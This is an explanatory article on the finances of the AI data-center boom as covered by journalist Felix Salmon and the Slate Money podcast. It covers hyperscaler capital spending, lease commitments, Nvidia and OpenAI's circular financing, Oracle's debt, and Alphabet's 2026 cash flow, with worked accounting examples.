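# Felix Salmon on the AI data-center spending boom

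## Felix Salmon's coverage and the size of the spending

Felix Salmon is a British-American financial journalist who writes for Bloomberg News and hosts *Slate Money*, a weekly podcast about business and finance from the online magazine Slate. Since 2025, he and his co-hosts have discussed the construction of data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) several times. These large buildings contain specialized chips that train AI models and run them for users. Five American companies drive most of the construction: Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Meta and Oracle. The industry calls them hyperscalers because they run cloud data centers on a very large scale.

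The companies building AI data centers are together spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and nobody yet knows whether AI will earn enough to repay it. If it does not, the boom will have been a bubble, a period in which investment or asset prices rise well beyond what later earnings can support.

### Salmon's career

Salmon began blogging in 1999 for the wire service Bridge News. He later worked for the economist Nouriel Roubini and the business magazine *Condé Nast Portfolio*. In 2009 he became a finance blogger at Reuters, where his work won a Gerald Loeb Award, an American prize for business journalism. He left in 2014 for Fusion, a television and digital venture, and started hosting *Slate Money* the same year. From August 2018 he was chief financial correspondent at the news site Axios. He left at the end of May 2025 (Roush, 2025, *Axios chief financial correspondent Salmon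 is departing*) and began at Bloomberg that September. He is a senior writer there (Roush, 2025, *Bloomberg hires Salmon as senior writer*).

Salmon's interest in how financiers handle risk long predates the AI boom. In 2009 he wrote a cover story for *Wired*, "Recipe for Disaster: The Formula That Killed Wall Street", about the Gaussian copula, a formula that banks used to price securities built from large pools of loans. The buyer of such a security can absorb a few defaults; the danger is that many borrowers default at once. The copula reduced that danger to a single number, the correlation between defaults. That number came from market prices in years when house prices were rising, and it was a poor guide once house prices fell nationwide.

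Salmon had written about the same danger before the crisis. In a June 2007 column, "Unpacking the Risks in the CDO Market", he argued that defaults on subprime mortgages could in theory spread to the safest layers of collateralized debt obligations (bundles of mortgage bonds and other loans) and freeze the credit markets. He also argued that no one could predict such a crisis from first principles. Data-center finance carries a similar risk that one failure could cause others, since some of its suppliers, builders and customers depend on one another's money.

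Salmon has also drawn criticism from other journalists for publishing a large estimate without corroboration. In 2021 he reported in Axios that thieves might have taken half of the unemployment money paid out during the pandemic, about $400 billion. The estimate came from a company that sells fraud prevention to state governments. This is one reason to compare claims about AI spending, including his, with company figures.

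### Where his views on AI spending appear

Much of the boom has taken place since Salmon left Axios. The last five stories on his Axios author page, *Felix Salmon*, all date from May 2025. Only one is about AI, and it covers exchange-traded funds, baskets of investments that trade like shares. Axios still covers data centers closely, but other reporters wrote its 2026 articles on the subject.

Salmon's fuller coverage is on the podcast Slate Money, which he hosts with Emily Peck and Elizabeth Spiers. In September 2025 they spent part of an episode, *Three-Headed AI Unicorn*, on the $100 billion that the chip maker Nvidia had said it would invest in its customer OpenAI. In the spring of 2026 they discussed OpenAI's latest funding round, Alphabet's first-quarter results, the demand for chips, and Allbirds, a sneaker company that announced a move into AI infrastructure. In its summary of the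 Allbirds episode, Slate calls the absurd-sounding venture "a pretty clever piece of financial engineering". All three hosts have also been guests on the Big Technology Podcast to discuss the economics of companies like OpenAI.

In its summaries of the episodes on the Nvidia deal, Alphabet's results, the chip boom and Allbirds, Slate credits the discussion to the hosts jointly. A view that appears only in one of those summaries is the program's view, and Peck or Spiers may have argued for it. Some episodes do not involve Salmon at all, such as Peck's April 2026 interview with the economist Daron Acemoglu about AI and jobs. Only Salmon's signed articles and his own spoken words are firm evidence of what he thinks.

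### Four accounting terms

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and power equipment. *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts it with recurring costs like salaries and electricity. Capex also excludes research and development, as Axios' *Tech dollars flood into AI data centers* explains, so a hyperscaler's capex is less than its total spending on AI.

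Operating cash flow is the cash a company's ordinary business brings in, before capital expenditure (capex). Free cash flow is what remains after subtracting capex. A firm with $100 billion of operating cash flow and $90 billion of capex has $10 billion of free cash flow, which it can use to pay dividends, buy back shares or repay debt. If it raises its capex to $110 billion, its free cash flow becomes minus $10 billion, and it has to draw on savings, borrow or sell new shares.

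Those proportions are close to the real ones. Early in 2026, forecasters expected the five hyperscalers to spend about 90 percent of that year's operating cash flow on data centers, up from a past average of about 40 percent. Planned spending has risen since then, and The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, that free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta had turned negative.

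Buying an asset reduces a company's profit more slowly than its cash, because the company spreads the cost over the asset's useful life and charges a share against profit each year. This charge is called depreciation. Suppose the firm in the example spends its entire $90 billion on servers and expects them to last six years. Its cash falls by $90 billion at once, but its profit falls by only $15 billion in the first year. If it buys another $90 billion of servers every year, the annual charge rises to $30 billion in the second year and $90 billion in the sixth. A company early in a building boom can therefore report healthy profits while most of its spending has yet to be charged against them.

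The company estimates the useful life itself. If it assumes the servers will last four years instead of six, the first year's charge is $22.5 billion. Since 2020, hyperscalers have generally lengthened the lives they assume for servers and network equipment, which raises reported profit, although Amazon shortened its estimate in 2025. Morgan Stanley has forecast that Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet could together book more than $680 billion of depreciation over four years.

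### How much the companies spend

Ten years ago Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent a combined $31 billion on capex. In 2025 the total was $359 billion by Bloomberg's calculation, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger*. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives a higher 2025 total for the four companies, about $410 billion. The latest plans for 2026 are in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). The four companies' plans add up to about $740 billion, less than the $828 billion in the headline.

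| Companies and period | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|
| Four companies, 2025 | $359 billion (Bloomberg) to about $410 billion (Tom's Hardware) |
| Amazon, 2026 plan | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet, 2026 plan | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft, 2026 plan | about $170 billion |
| Meta, 2026 plan | up to $145 billion |
| Four companies, sum of 2026 plans | up to about $740 billion |

The two counts for 2025 differ by about $50 billion, so these totals are only approximate. Goldman Sachs has a third number, $398 billion of AI capex, which Fortune (2026) included in a January roundup of Wall Street estimates. Analysts have to decide whether to include leased equipment and how to fit Microsoft, whose financial year ends in June, into a calendar year. On any of the counts, the 2026 plans are at least 80 percent above the 2025 total.

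Predictions of a pause in spending have fared badly. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that it could build a leading AI model with fewer and less powerful chips, and Nvidia lost $600 billion of market value in one day. Investors at the time expected the four companies to spend over $300 billion that year. Axios' *DeepSeek's great news for the corporate world* (2025) predicted that all four would revisit their assumptions within the week. In *Strategy*, the credit research firm CreditSights thought a "digestion phase" might begin as early as the second half of 2025.

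Amazon budgeted $105 billion for 2025, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, dismissed the idea that cheaper models would reduce spending. *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise* reports that the budget was 35 percent above the previous year's, which implies that Amazon spent roughly $78 billion in 2024. Its plan for 2026 is nearly three times the 2024 figure.

Forecasts for 2026 have also been revised upward. In January Goldman Sachs expected $539 billion of AI capex for the year. Soon afterward, the four companies' own guidance totaled about $650 billion. By May Goldman Sachs had raised its forecast to $700 billion. Axios' *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing* (2026) includes that figure along with several estimates above $1 trillion for 2027.

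These totals are plans, and spending started the year well below the pace they require. In late April the Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman (2026) put the four companies' capex at more than $130 billion for the quarter. To reach $740 billion for the calendar year, they would have to average about $200 billion a quarter for the rest of the year.

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, told analysts in 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". Each company fears being short of computing power when its rivals are not, and it can have that fear even if the industry as a whole is building too much. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, puts business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-center shells at 2.5 percent of American GDP in the third quarter of 2026.

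### What the totals include

Not all of this money goes to AI. Amazon's capex also pays for its retail warehouses, and all four companies need ordinary computing capacity for products that predate the boom. Early in 2025, CreditSights estimated that about $200 billion of the roughly $350 billion the four planned to spend that year, or a little under 60 percent, was related to AI. The share has probably risen since. AInauten's *The data center era that's reshaping America*, a short summary of an Axios story, puts it at roughly three quarters for 2026. That would make the AI part of the four companies' plans about $555 billion. Both shares are rough, because a company can use the same building, and often the same servers, for AI and other work.

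Oracle needs separate treatment because it is smaller than the other four companies and its financial year ends in May, so its capex does not fit neatly into a calendar-year table. Some counts include it anyway. The AInauten summary puts spending by all five hyperscalers at more than $750 billion in 2026, up 67 percent from 2025. That total and the four companies' October plans come from different counts, so subtracting one from the other would not give a reliable figure for Oracle.

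Investors have been watching Oracle's debt in particular. Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026) reports that the price of Oracle's credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, had risen by July 2026. By July 22, the five companies together had raised nearly $302 billion that year by selling shares and bonds.

### Commitments beyond this year's capex

Capex covers what a company spends in a given year but leaves out contracts for later years, which have grown very large. A hyperscaler often signs a long lease on a data center that a developer has yet to finish. Accounting rules let the company disclose that lease in the notes to its financial statements and keep it off the balance sheet until the lease begins. Fortune (2026), in a July article on hidden borrowing, calls the practice legitimate and notes that much of the debt will become official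 when the data centers start operating.

In February 2026 the credit rating agency Moody's counted $969 billion of total commitments by the five hyperscalers, including $662 billion for data-center leases that had not yet started (Fortune, 2026). By July Moody's put off-balance-sheet deals alone at $1.2 trillion, with more than $820 billion tied to data centers still under construction. The same month, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei put what it called "hidden debts" at about $1.65 trillion.

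The largest figure came in late October, when Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments by the same five companies. According to The Next Web, that total includes data centers, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some items unrelated to AI. Bloomberg included more kinds of contract than Moody's, so the rise from $969 billion to $3 trillion overstates how fast the obligations grew.

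The $3 trillion also cannot simply be added to the annual plans, because the two figures overlap. When a company pays for equipment it has already promised to buy, the payment counts as capex in that year. Three trillion dollars is about four years of spending at the 2026 rate, but a 30-year lease spreads its cost over a much longer time.

The commitments limit what a company can do if demand disappoints. It can cancel a data center it has only budgeted for, but it must pay rent on one it has leased even if customers don't want the computing power. Moody's treats the off-balance-sheet deals as equivalent to debt for that reason. Even so, in July it considered the hyperscalers' balance sheets among the strongest of any companies and saw no imminent risk to their investment-grade ratings.

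## Who pays for OpenAI's data centers

OpenAI loses money, so it cannot pay for data centers out of operating cash flow as the largest hyperscalers did early in the boom. Its suppliers pay first and count on OpenAI to repay them from future sales. By November 2025, the companies that provide its data centers, chips and computing power had taken on about $96 billion of debt, according to a Financial Times analysis reported by Fortune (2025). OpenAI had made commitments worth $1.4 trillion.

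### Nvidia's investment in its own customer

In September 2025 Nvidia said it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI to help build data centers equipped with Nvidia chips. Salmon, Peck and Spiers discussed the deal with their guest, Max Chafkin of Bloomberg, in "Three-Headed AI Unicorn", the September 27 episode of their podcast, Slate Money. According to the episode description, they examined the deal's complexities and why it might feed the argument that the AI boom is a bubble. The description does not call the boom a bubble or give Salmon's view of the boom or the financing.

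The deal fits the usual definition of circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI and Nvidia Are at the Centre of a Trillion-Dollar Circular Investment* quotes Bloomberg's reporting on a longer loop, in which Nvidia invests in OpenAI, OpenAI buys computing power from Oracle, and Oracle spends billions on Nvidia chips to provide it.

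Even if Nvidia invests the full $100 billion, its money would cover at most a fifth of the cost of OpenAI's planned data centers. The technology analyst Evans (2025) estimates that the data centers, which would have 10 gigawatts of capacity, could cost $500 billion to $600 billion.

### A worked example

Suppose Nvidia buys $10 billion of new shares in OpenAI. OpenAI spends $3 billion of the money on salaries and electricity and pays the other $7 billion to a data-center operator, which uses it to buy Nvidia chips. Suppose the chips cost Nvidia $2 billion to make.

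| Nvidia's position | After it delivers the chips | If OpenAI then fails |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from the chips | $7 billion | $7 billion, already collected |
| Profit on the chips | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Value of its OpenAI shares | $10 billion | zero |
| Cash, compared with the start | down $5 billion | down $5 billion |
| Overall gain or loss | $5 billion gain | $5 billion loss |

If OpenAI fails, Nvidia keeps the revenue from the chips, because the operator has already paid for them. But it loses its $10 billion of OpenAI shares, which is twice its profit on the chips, and any later orders it expected from OpenAI. Because the profit comes before any loss, circular deals can make a supplier look healthier than it is while a boom lasts.

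The shares can also add to Nvidia's reported profit. If OpenAI sells new shares of the same kind at a price 50 percent higher, American accounting rules generally let Nvidia raise the value of its stake from $10 billion to $15 billion and report a $5 billion gain. Nvidia receives no cash from this, and the gain disappears if the share price falls back.

Now suppose the operator borrows the $7 billion and OpenAI pays it back through five years of rent. Nvidia books the same revenue on delivery. If OpenAI fails after one year, then ignoring interest, it has paid $1.4 billion and the operator still owes its lenders $5.6 billion. The operator is left with a building full of used chips. This is closer to how Oracle and its partners have financed data centers for OpenAI.

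Nvidia disputed part of the description of the deal as circular, telling the research firm Bernstein that OpenAI would not use the investment for "direct purchases" of Nvidia products, according to Axios' *Nvidia's $100B OpenAI investment fuels AI bubble fears* (2025). That assurance does little to rule out circular funding, because OpenAI can pay a data-center operator that buys the chips, and any Nvidia cash it spends on buildings frees other cash for chips.

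### The case for vendor finance

Suppliers in many industries help their customers pay, a practice called vendor finance (Fortune 2025). A carmaker, for example, lends a driver the money for a car, and the driver repays the loan out of wages. The sale is real even though the carmaker's own money comes back to it, because the driver wanted the car and had an income from elsewhere. By the same reasoning, Nvidia's investment in OpenAI is sound if the people and businesses that use OpenAI's products eventually pay enough to cover the cost of the chips.

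Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, expects that they will. In an interview that Fortune (2025) covered, he based his argument on inference, the computing a model does each time somebody uses it. Companies train models in bursts, but inference runs constantly and grows with every new user and every longer task. Nvidia also has customers with large, profitable businesses of their own. By Axios' count, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Tesla together accounted for more than 40 percent of Nvidia's revenue at the time of the deal.

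The telecoms boom of the late 1990s is the usual counterexample, and Evans drew the comparison as soon as Nvidia announced its investment. Equipment makers such as Lucent lent money to young telephone and internet companies, which used it to buy the lenders' equipment. Demand for data grew enormously, but too late for many of the borrowers. When they failed, the equipment makers lost both their customers and the money they had lent. So even if Huang is right about inference, Nvidia could lose money on OpenAI if the revenue comes too late to cover OpenAI's bills.

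OpenAI's revenue has grown quickly. An investor quoted by Fortune (2025) in September 2025 put it at $10 billion. A headline on The Information's *Why Oracle is Cutting Thousands, Claude Code Leak* (2026) put it at nearly $6 billion for the first quarter of 2026 alone, or about $24 billion at an annual rate. End customers are therefore paying something, but OpenAI's contract with Oracle averages $60 billion a year, two and a half times that annual rate, and OpenAI also has other suppliers and staff to pay.

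### Stargate and the Oracle contract

OpenAI's first large plan for its own data centers was Stargate, a venture it announced in January 2025 with the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, Oracle, and the United Arab Emirates investment company MGX. The partners said they would invest $100 billion at first and another $400 billion over the following four years.

SoftBank and OpenAI were to be the largest shareholders in Stargate's first stage, with smaller contributions from Oracle and MGX. Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?*, which does not carry Salmon's byline, reported that part of the first $100 billion would be debt that SoftBank was responsible for raising. The other $400 billion would come from existing investors, new investors and lenders, so the partners had announced the total before they had found most of the money.

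At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, the money came from elsewhere. Press reports from 2025, which the technology writer Siegler quotes at length, describe several layers of ownership:

- Crusoe, a data-center developer, and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own the site and raised $15 billion in debt and equity to build on it.
- Oracle agreed to lease the site for 15 years and planned to buy about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips to put in it.
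- OpenAI rents the computing power from Oracle.

The Stargate company itself had not invested in Abilene. The name Stargate now refers to a set of data centers that Oracle and its financial backers pay for, and OpenAI's main contribution is a promise to rent them.

OpenAI made that promise in a contract it signed with Oracle in 2025, reportedly for $300 billion over five years. Oracle's shares rose 36 percent in a day on the news. Skeptics immediately asked how OpenAI would pay. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who says he is "not an AI bubble person", wrote that investors' confusion was understandable because the company had not yet won approval to convert to a for-profit structure.

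Oracle also faces a risk because it owes rent at Abilene for 15 years, while its agreement with OpenAI lasts five. If OpenAI does not renew, Oracle must find other customers for the remaining ten years, and by then the first chips will be old.

### Oracle's borrowing

Oracle's financing for a campus in Saline Township, Michigan, indicates what lenders now charge. According to daily.dev, the deal totaled $16.3 billion, the largest debt package ever for a single technology site. American banks pulled back because they doubted that demand for AI infrastructure would last, and the bond manager PIMCO anchored the deal with about $10 billion. The bonds pay 7.5 percent a year for 19.5 years, or $750 million in annual interest on $10 billion.

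The campus, rather than Oracle's balance sheet, secures those bonds. If the payments stop, the bondholders' main protection is a claim on a very large, specialized building in Michigan, whose value depends on whether anyone else wants to rent it. The deal is part of $72 billion of debt that Oracle has arranged with its data-center partners across four states.

Oracle has $553 billion of signed contracts for services it has yet to deliver, but a large share of that is from OpenAI and depends on OpenAI's ability to pay. Shareholders have become doubtful. By May 2026 Oracle's shares had fallen more than 43 percent since the OpenAI contract, according to a Fast Company article that Blizine reposted, and Oracle's credit rating was just above junk, the grade for risky borrowers.

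Construction has also been slow. Where's Your Ed At's *How OpenAI Kills Oracle*, an undated article in a newsletter very critical of the AI industry, describes Abilene as the only Stargate site anywhere near completion and five others, in Texas, Wisconsin, New Mexico and Michigan, as land with a few steel beams at most. In New Mexico, regulators repeatedly refused permits for a gas pipeline to power Oracle's Project Jupiter. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that Oracle had cited force majeure there, a legal defense that events outside a company's control prevent it from meeting its obligations.

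### OpenAI's $122 billion funding round

OpenAI has also raised money from shareholders. At the start of April 2026 it completed a $122 billion funding round at a valuation of $852 billion. Equity is safer than debt for a company with uncertain revenue, because shareholders have no right to interest or repayment and take the first losses if the business fails. However, $122 billion would cover only about two years of spending at the average rate of the Oracle contract.

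The hosts of Slate Money discussed the funding round in the April 4 episode, "Spice World". According to Slate's description, they considered what it meant for private and public markets and tried to make sense of the "astronomical valuations" of OpenAI and SpaceX. The description includes no estimate by Salmon of OpenAI's value.

The largest stock-market flotation up to then was Saudi Aramco's in 2019, which raised $29.4 billion (Evans, 2026). OpenAI raised four times as much without listing its shares. As a private company, it does not have to publish quarterly accounts, so outsiders have less information about whether it can meet its commitments to Oracle and others. The valuation was about 35 times OpenAI's annualized first-quarter revenue. Evans called the OpenAI and SpaceX valuations bets on "an essentially unknowable future".

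### Allbirds

Two weeks later, in "Allbirds Aren't Real", the hosts discussed a much smaller company. Allbirds made wool sneakers that were popular in Silicon Valley. It went public in 2021 at a valuation of nearly $4 billion, and by April 14, 2026, its market value had dropped to $21 million, according to *Allbirds Just Became an AI Company. That Should Worry You*. The next day it announced that it would become an AI infrastructure company called NewBird AI.

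Allbirds agreed to sell its brand and shoe business to American Exchange Group for $39 million. The remaining company had no shoes to sell but kept its stock-market listing under the ticker BIRD, as One Foot Tsunami's *Pivoting From Shoes to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. As part of the same transaction, an institutional investor agreed to provide up to $50 million through a convertible financing facility, according to the company's announcement, which appears alongside a commentary by Dewey (2026). NewBird planned to spend the money on AI chips and lease them to customers who could not get reliable capacity elsewhere, Fortune (2026) reported.

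A convertible loan is one that the lender can exchange for shares. If an investor lends $1 million with the right to convert at $5 a share, it can exchange the loan for 200,000 shares. If the share price rises to $20, those shares are worth $4 million. If the price falls to $1, the investor can keep the loan and ask for its money back. The investor can therefore gain a great deal if the announcement pushes up the share price, while still having some protection if the plan fails.

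In *From wool sneakers to GPUs*, Wahba (2026) described the company as having no history in the field and reported that its shares were up 600 percent in afternoon trading after the announcement. Other reports that day gave gains of more than 700 percent and 875 percent. A 700 percent rise would have taken the company's value from $21 million to $168 million, more than three times the money it had arranged to spend on chips.

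The deal's structure supports the program's view that this was clever financial engineering. Capital Brief called it a backdoor listing, in which a new computing business reached the stock market without the cost and scrutiny of a flotation, and the owners of a nearly worthless company got something for its stock-market listing. That doesn't show whether NewBird can make money renting out chips. Anyone who bought shares after the price jumped paid mostly for the association with AI, and their stake shrinks each time the lender converts part of its loan into shares.

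Only $50 million was at stake, an amount the four largest hyperscalers would spend about every 35 minutes under their 2026 plans. Allbirds is better evidence of stock-market investors' mood in April 2026 than of data-center finances.

### Nvidia as guarantor

By the summer of 2026 Nvidia was also helping OpenAI lease data-center space. OpenAI wanted space in Ohio, at what would be the largest data center ever built, but the landlord, its Stargate partner SoftBank, did not want to depend on a tenant without an investment-grade credit rating. Nvidia therefore agreed to a $250 billion backstop, a promise to guarantee OpenAI's lease. Hoffman (2026), in *AI labs flock to the Bank of Jensen*, compared Nvidia to a parent who cosigns the lease on a first apartment. The chip maker Broadcom had done the same for OpenAI's rival Anthropic a few weeks earlier.

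Unlike the share purchase in the worked example, a guarantee requires no payment from Nvidia at the start and gives it no shares. If OpenAI stops paying rent, Nvidia becomes liable for the rent and, at the same time, loses one of its largest sources of chip orders. The $100 billion figure from 2025 was the most Nvidia might invest over several years. The backstop is two and a half times as large, and how much of it Nvidia will have to pay depends almost entirely on OpenAI.

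Critics compared Nvidia's role to that of AIG, the insurer that guaranteed mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, including the collateralized debt obligations Salmon had warned about in 2007. AIG's guarantee made risky securities look safe, and when they all lost value at once, it could not pay. Hoffman thinks the comparison is partly right, in that risky AI projects are relying on the good credit of Nvidia, Broadcom and Google. But AIG had no need to be involved in mortgages, while Nvidia needs somebody to build data centers for its chips. Hoffman adds that most guarantees of this kind turn out fine, but leaves open whether this one will.

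### Krugman's prediction and the evidence on borrowing

On October 29, 2026, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) predicted in *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?* that much of the planned construction would not happen on schedule, mainly because the money would run out. The boom has outgrown the cash of companies like Google and Microsoft and now depends on borrowing, and lenders have begun to doubt that AI companies will earn enough to repay them. Krugman expects cheaper Chinese models, which are less powerful but good enough for many businesses, to limit what American companies can charge.

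He also expects public opposition to block projects, and cites New York State's one-year moratorium on large new data centers and Oracle's failure to get permits in New Mexico. He does not think either obstacle will stop AI investment completely. He would welcome a slowdown, because a bubble that deflates early does less damage than one that bursts after companies have spent the rest of the money.

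The best evidence for Krugman's view is that the prices of credit default swaps on several AI companies have risen steeply since the summer, most of all for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Hoffman noted in July that swaps on Oracle, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Broadcom and Nvidia had all recently reached record prices. Krugman's view also fits the Michigan financing, from which banks withdrew, and the Ohio lease, which needed Nvidia's guarantee.

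Credit is still generally available. PIMCO provided financing in Michigan after the banks pulled out, though on expensive terms. The five hyperscalers had raised nearly $302 billion from shares and bonds by late July. Data-center debt has grown so fast that credit analysts now track it as a separate category, according to The Information's *AI Data Center Debt Is Showing Up Everywhere*. Swap prices are also an imperfect measure of willingness to lend, because a bank that has just made a large loan may buy swaps to protect itself, which pushes the price up. So far the evidence suggests that lenders are charging more for risk and that the weakest borrowers need backing from a stronger company, which is a narrower claim than Krugman's.

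His prediction may prove right later, because the need for outside money is still growing. In 2025 Morgan Stanley estimated that large technology companies would spend about $3 trillion on AI infrastructure through 2028 and that their own cash would cover only half (Michigan Public, 2025). The Institute for New Economic Thinking cites another projection, in which data centers would need about $700 billion in funding in 2026, which hyperscalers' cash and the market for highly rated bonds could probably supply. By 2030 the need would exceed $1.4 trillion, more than those sources could provide in their present form. Four of the hyperscalers alone now plan to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, so borrowers may reach that limit sooner than projected.

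## Alphabet's 2026 results and whether the spending can pay

Unlike OpenAI, Alphabet could still pay for its own data centers at the start of 2026, so its accounts are a more direct test of whether the equipment earns back what it cost. On April 29 it reported first-quarter revenue of $109.9 billion, up 22 percent from a year earlier. Salmon, Peck and Spiers discussed the results in the May 2 episode of Slate Money. The episode description in Acast's *Google Gets Its Bag* calls the revenue "incredible" and attributes it partly to the computing needs of the AI boom.

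The hosts also discussed reasons such a quarter might not predict future growth well, including changes in how people find information online. It is unclear how much of this doubt is Salmon's own.

### Search advertising

Search and related advertising brought in $60.4 billion of the quarter's revenue, or 55 percent. If people take their questions to a chatbot, or read an AI answer at the top of Google's own results, they may never click on an ad.

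Later results give this worry some support. Search revenue growth slowed from 17 percent in the second quarter to 12 percent in the third, when revenue was about $1.6 billion below analysts' forecasts. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that paid clicks rose 8 percent that quarter, compared with 11 percent over the first nine months. Each click also cost advertisers 4 percent more.

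However, Pichai said that search queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years, according to 凤凰网's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026), a Chinese report on the results. The slowdown is in the clicks that advertisers pay for. AI answers that leave users no reason to click could be the cause, but so could a weaker advertising market.

### The first and third quarters compared

| Alphabet, 2026 | First quarter | Third quarter |
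|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $109.9 billion | $127.6 billion |
| Google Cloud revenue | $20.0 billion | $30.7 billion |
| Cloud growth from a year earlier | 63% | 103% |
| Cloud order backlog | $462 billion | $561 billion |
| Cloud operating income | $6.6 billion | $11.1 billion |
| Total operating income | $39.7 billion | $40.6 billion |
| Net income | $62.6 billion | $26.2 billion |
| Operating cash flow | $45.8 billion | $42.3 billion |
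| Capex | $35.7 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Free cash flow | $10.1 billion | –$9.1 billion |

The first-quarter segment profits come from Alphabet (2026). The third-quarter Cloud profit comes from a South Korean news report, *알파벳, 2분기 연속 잉여현금흐름 적자...시간외 10%대 급락* (정, 2026). The backlog is the value of signed customer contracts for services and equipment that Google has yet to deliver.

Net income is a poor measure of how the AI business is doing. Fortune (2026), citing a footnote in Alphabet's earnings release, attributed about $28.7 billion of the first-quarter profit to an increase in the value of Alphabet's stakes in private companies, mainly the AI lab Anthropic. The increase brought in no cash. In the third quarter, Alphabet's stakes in Anthropic and the rocket company SpaceX fell in value, which reduced earnings by 55 cents per share, or roughly $7 billion. Those two changes account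 for nearly all of the fall in net income between the quarters.

Operating income, which excludes these revaluations, barely changed. Cloud's operating income rose by $4.5 billion, but Alphabet records much of its AI model research outside Cloud, under "Alphabet-level activities", where the loss grew from $5.4 billion to $7.7 billion. Profit from Google Services, which includes search and YouTube, also fell by more than $1 billion.

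### How free cash flow turned negative

Alphabet's free cash flow fell by $19.2 billion between the first and third quarters. Higher capex accounts for $15.7 billion of that and lower operating cash flow for the rest. Kataria (2026) notes in *Alphabet postQ* that free cash flow was already negative in the second quarter, even though revenue beat forecasts.

Alphabet still reported a $26.2 billion profit for the third quarter, because most of the depreciation on its new servers falls in later years. It covered the cash shortfall by selling investors $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes that quarter, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. The sales raised more than four times the shortfall.

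Alphabet is in no immediate financial danger. According to AlphaSense's *Alphabet Inc Earnings* (2026), it ended September with $265.1 billion of cash and marketable securities and $125.1 billion of long-term debt, and its free cash flow over the previous 12 months was still positive, at $19.7 billion.

Free cash flow will probably be worse next quarter. To meet its 2026 guidance of $195 billion to $205 billion, Alphabet has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion by the end of December. If operating cash flow stays at $42.3 billion, free cash flow will be between minus $21 billion and minus $31 billion. Sekera, a strategist quoted in Morningstar's *How Alphabet Is Building an End-to-End AI Business* (2026), had already predicted negative free cash flow for both 2026 and 2027 but still considered the shares a good buy. The shares fell 12.64 percent on October 29, the day after the third-quarter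 results, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026).

Meta's free cash flow had also turned negative by October. Its capex was $72 billion in 2025, and in April it raised its 2026 guidance to between $125 billion and $145 billion. It spent only $19.8 billion in the first quarter. Wachter and Wachter (2026) calculate in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that it would need to average about $38 billion, nearly twice as much, in each of the other three quarters. Advertising provides almost all of Meta's revenue and could not grow that fast. Meta attributed the $10 billion increase in its guidance mainly to higher component prices, which means much of the increase buys no additional computing power.

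The other three hyperscalers are also spending heavily. Amazon's capex was $44.2 billion in the first quarter, when revenue at its cloud business, AWS, grew 28 percent. Microsoft spent $30.9 billion that quarter and had $627 billion of commercial orders still to fulfill. Oracle is spending the most relative to its revenue. It expected capex of $50 billion on revenue of $67 billion in the financial year to May 2026, or 75 cents for every dollar of sales, compared with Alphabet's 40 cents in the third quarter.

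### What $100 billion of equipment must earn

A company building something profitable can still have negative free cash flow at first, because it spends before it earns. Whether the spending pays off depends on how much cash the equipment brings in before it wears out or becomes obsolete.

Suppose a company spends $100 billion on equipment that lasts five years, and wants to earn 10 percent a year on the money still tied up in it. For a cost *C*, a rate of return *r* and a life of *n* years, the equal annual sum it needs is:

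*C* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

With these numbers, the company must have about $26.4 billion left each year after paying for electricity, staff and repairs. In the first year, $10 billion of that is the return on the $100 billion, and the other $16.4 billion recovers part of the original cost. In the second year, only $83.6 billion remains to be recovered, so the return is $8.4 billion and the other $18.0 billion goes toward the cost. By the end of the fifth year, the company has recovered the full $100 billion.

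The table repeats the calculation for other equipment lifespans. Its last two columns show the yearly depreciation charge and the profit before interest and tax that the company would report if the equipment brought in $30 billion a year after running costs.

| Life of the equipment | Cash needed each year to earn 10% | Yearly depreciation | Reported profit on $30 billion of cash |
|---|---|---|---|
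| 3 years | $40.2 billion | $33.3 billion | –$3.3 billion |
| 4 years | $31.5 billion | $25.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| 5 years | $26.4 billion | $20.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| 6 years | $23.0 billion | $16.7 billion | $13.3 billion |

To give the same return on the same investment, equipment that lasts three years has to earn 75 percent more each year than equipment that lasts six. A company that overestimates how long its equipment will last cannot easily make up the difference later. A company that spends $100 billion on chips and expects them to last six years would need to bring in $23.0 billion a year to earn a 10 percent return. If it sets its prices on that basis and customers stop paying for the chips after five years, its return falls to about 4.8 percent. If they stop after four, it has collected only $92 billion and never recovers what it spent. This can happen while the chips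 still work, because newer ones may do the same work so much more cheaply that nobody will pay enough to cover the cost of running the old ones.

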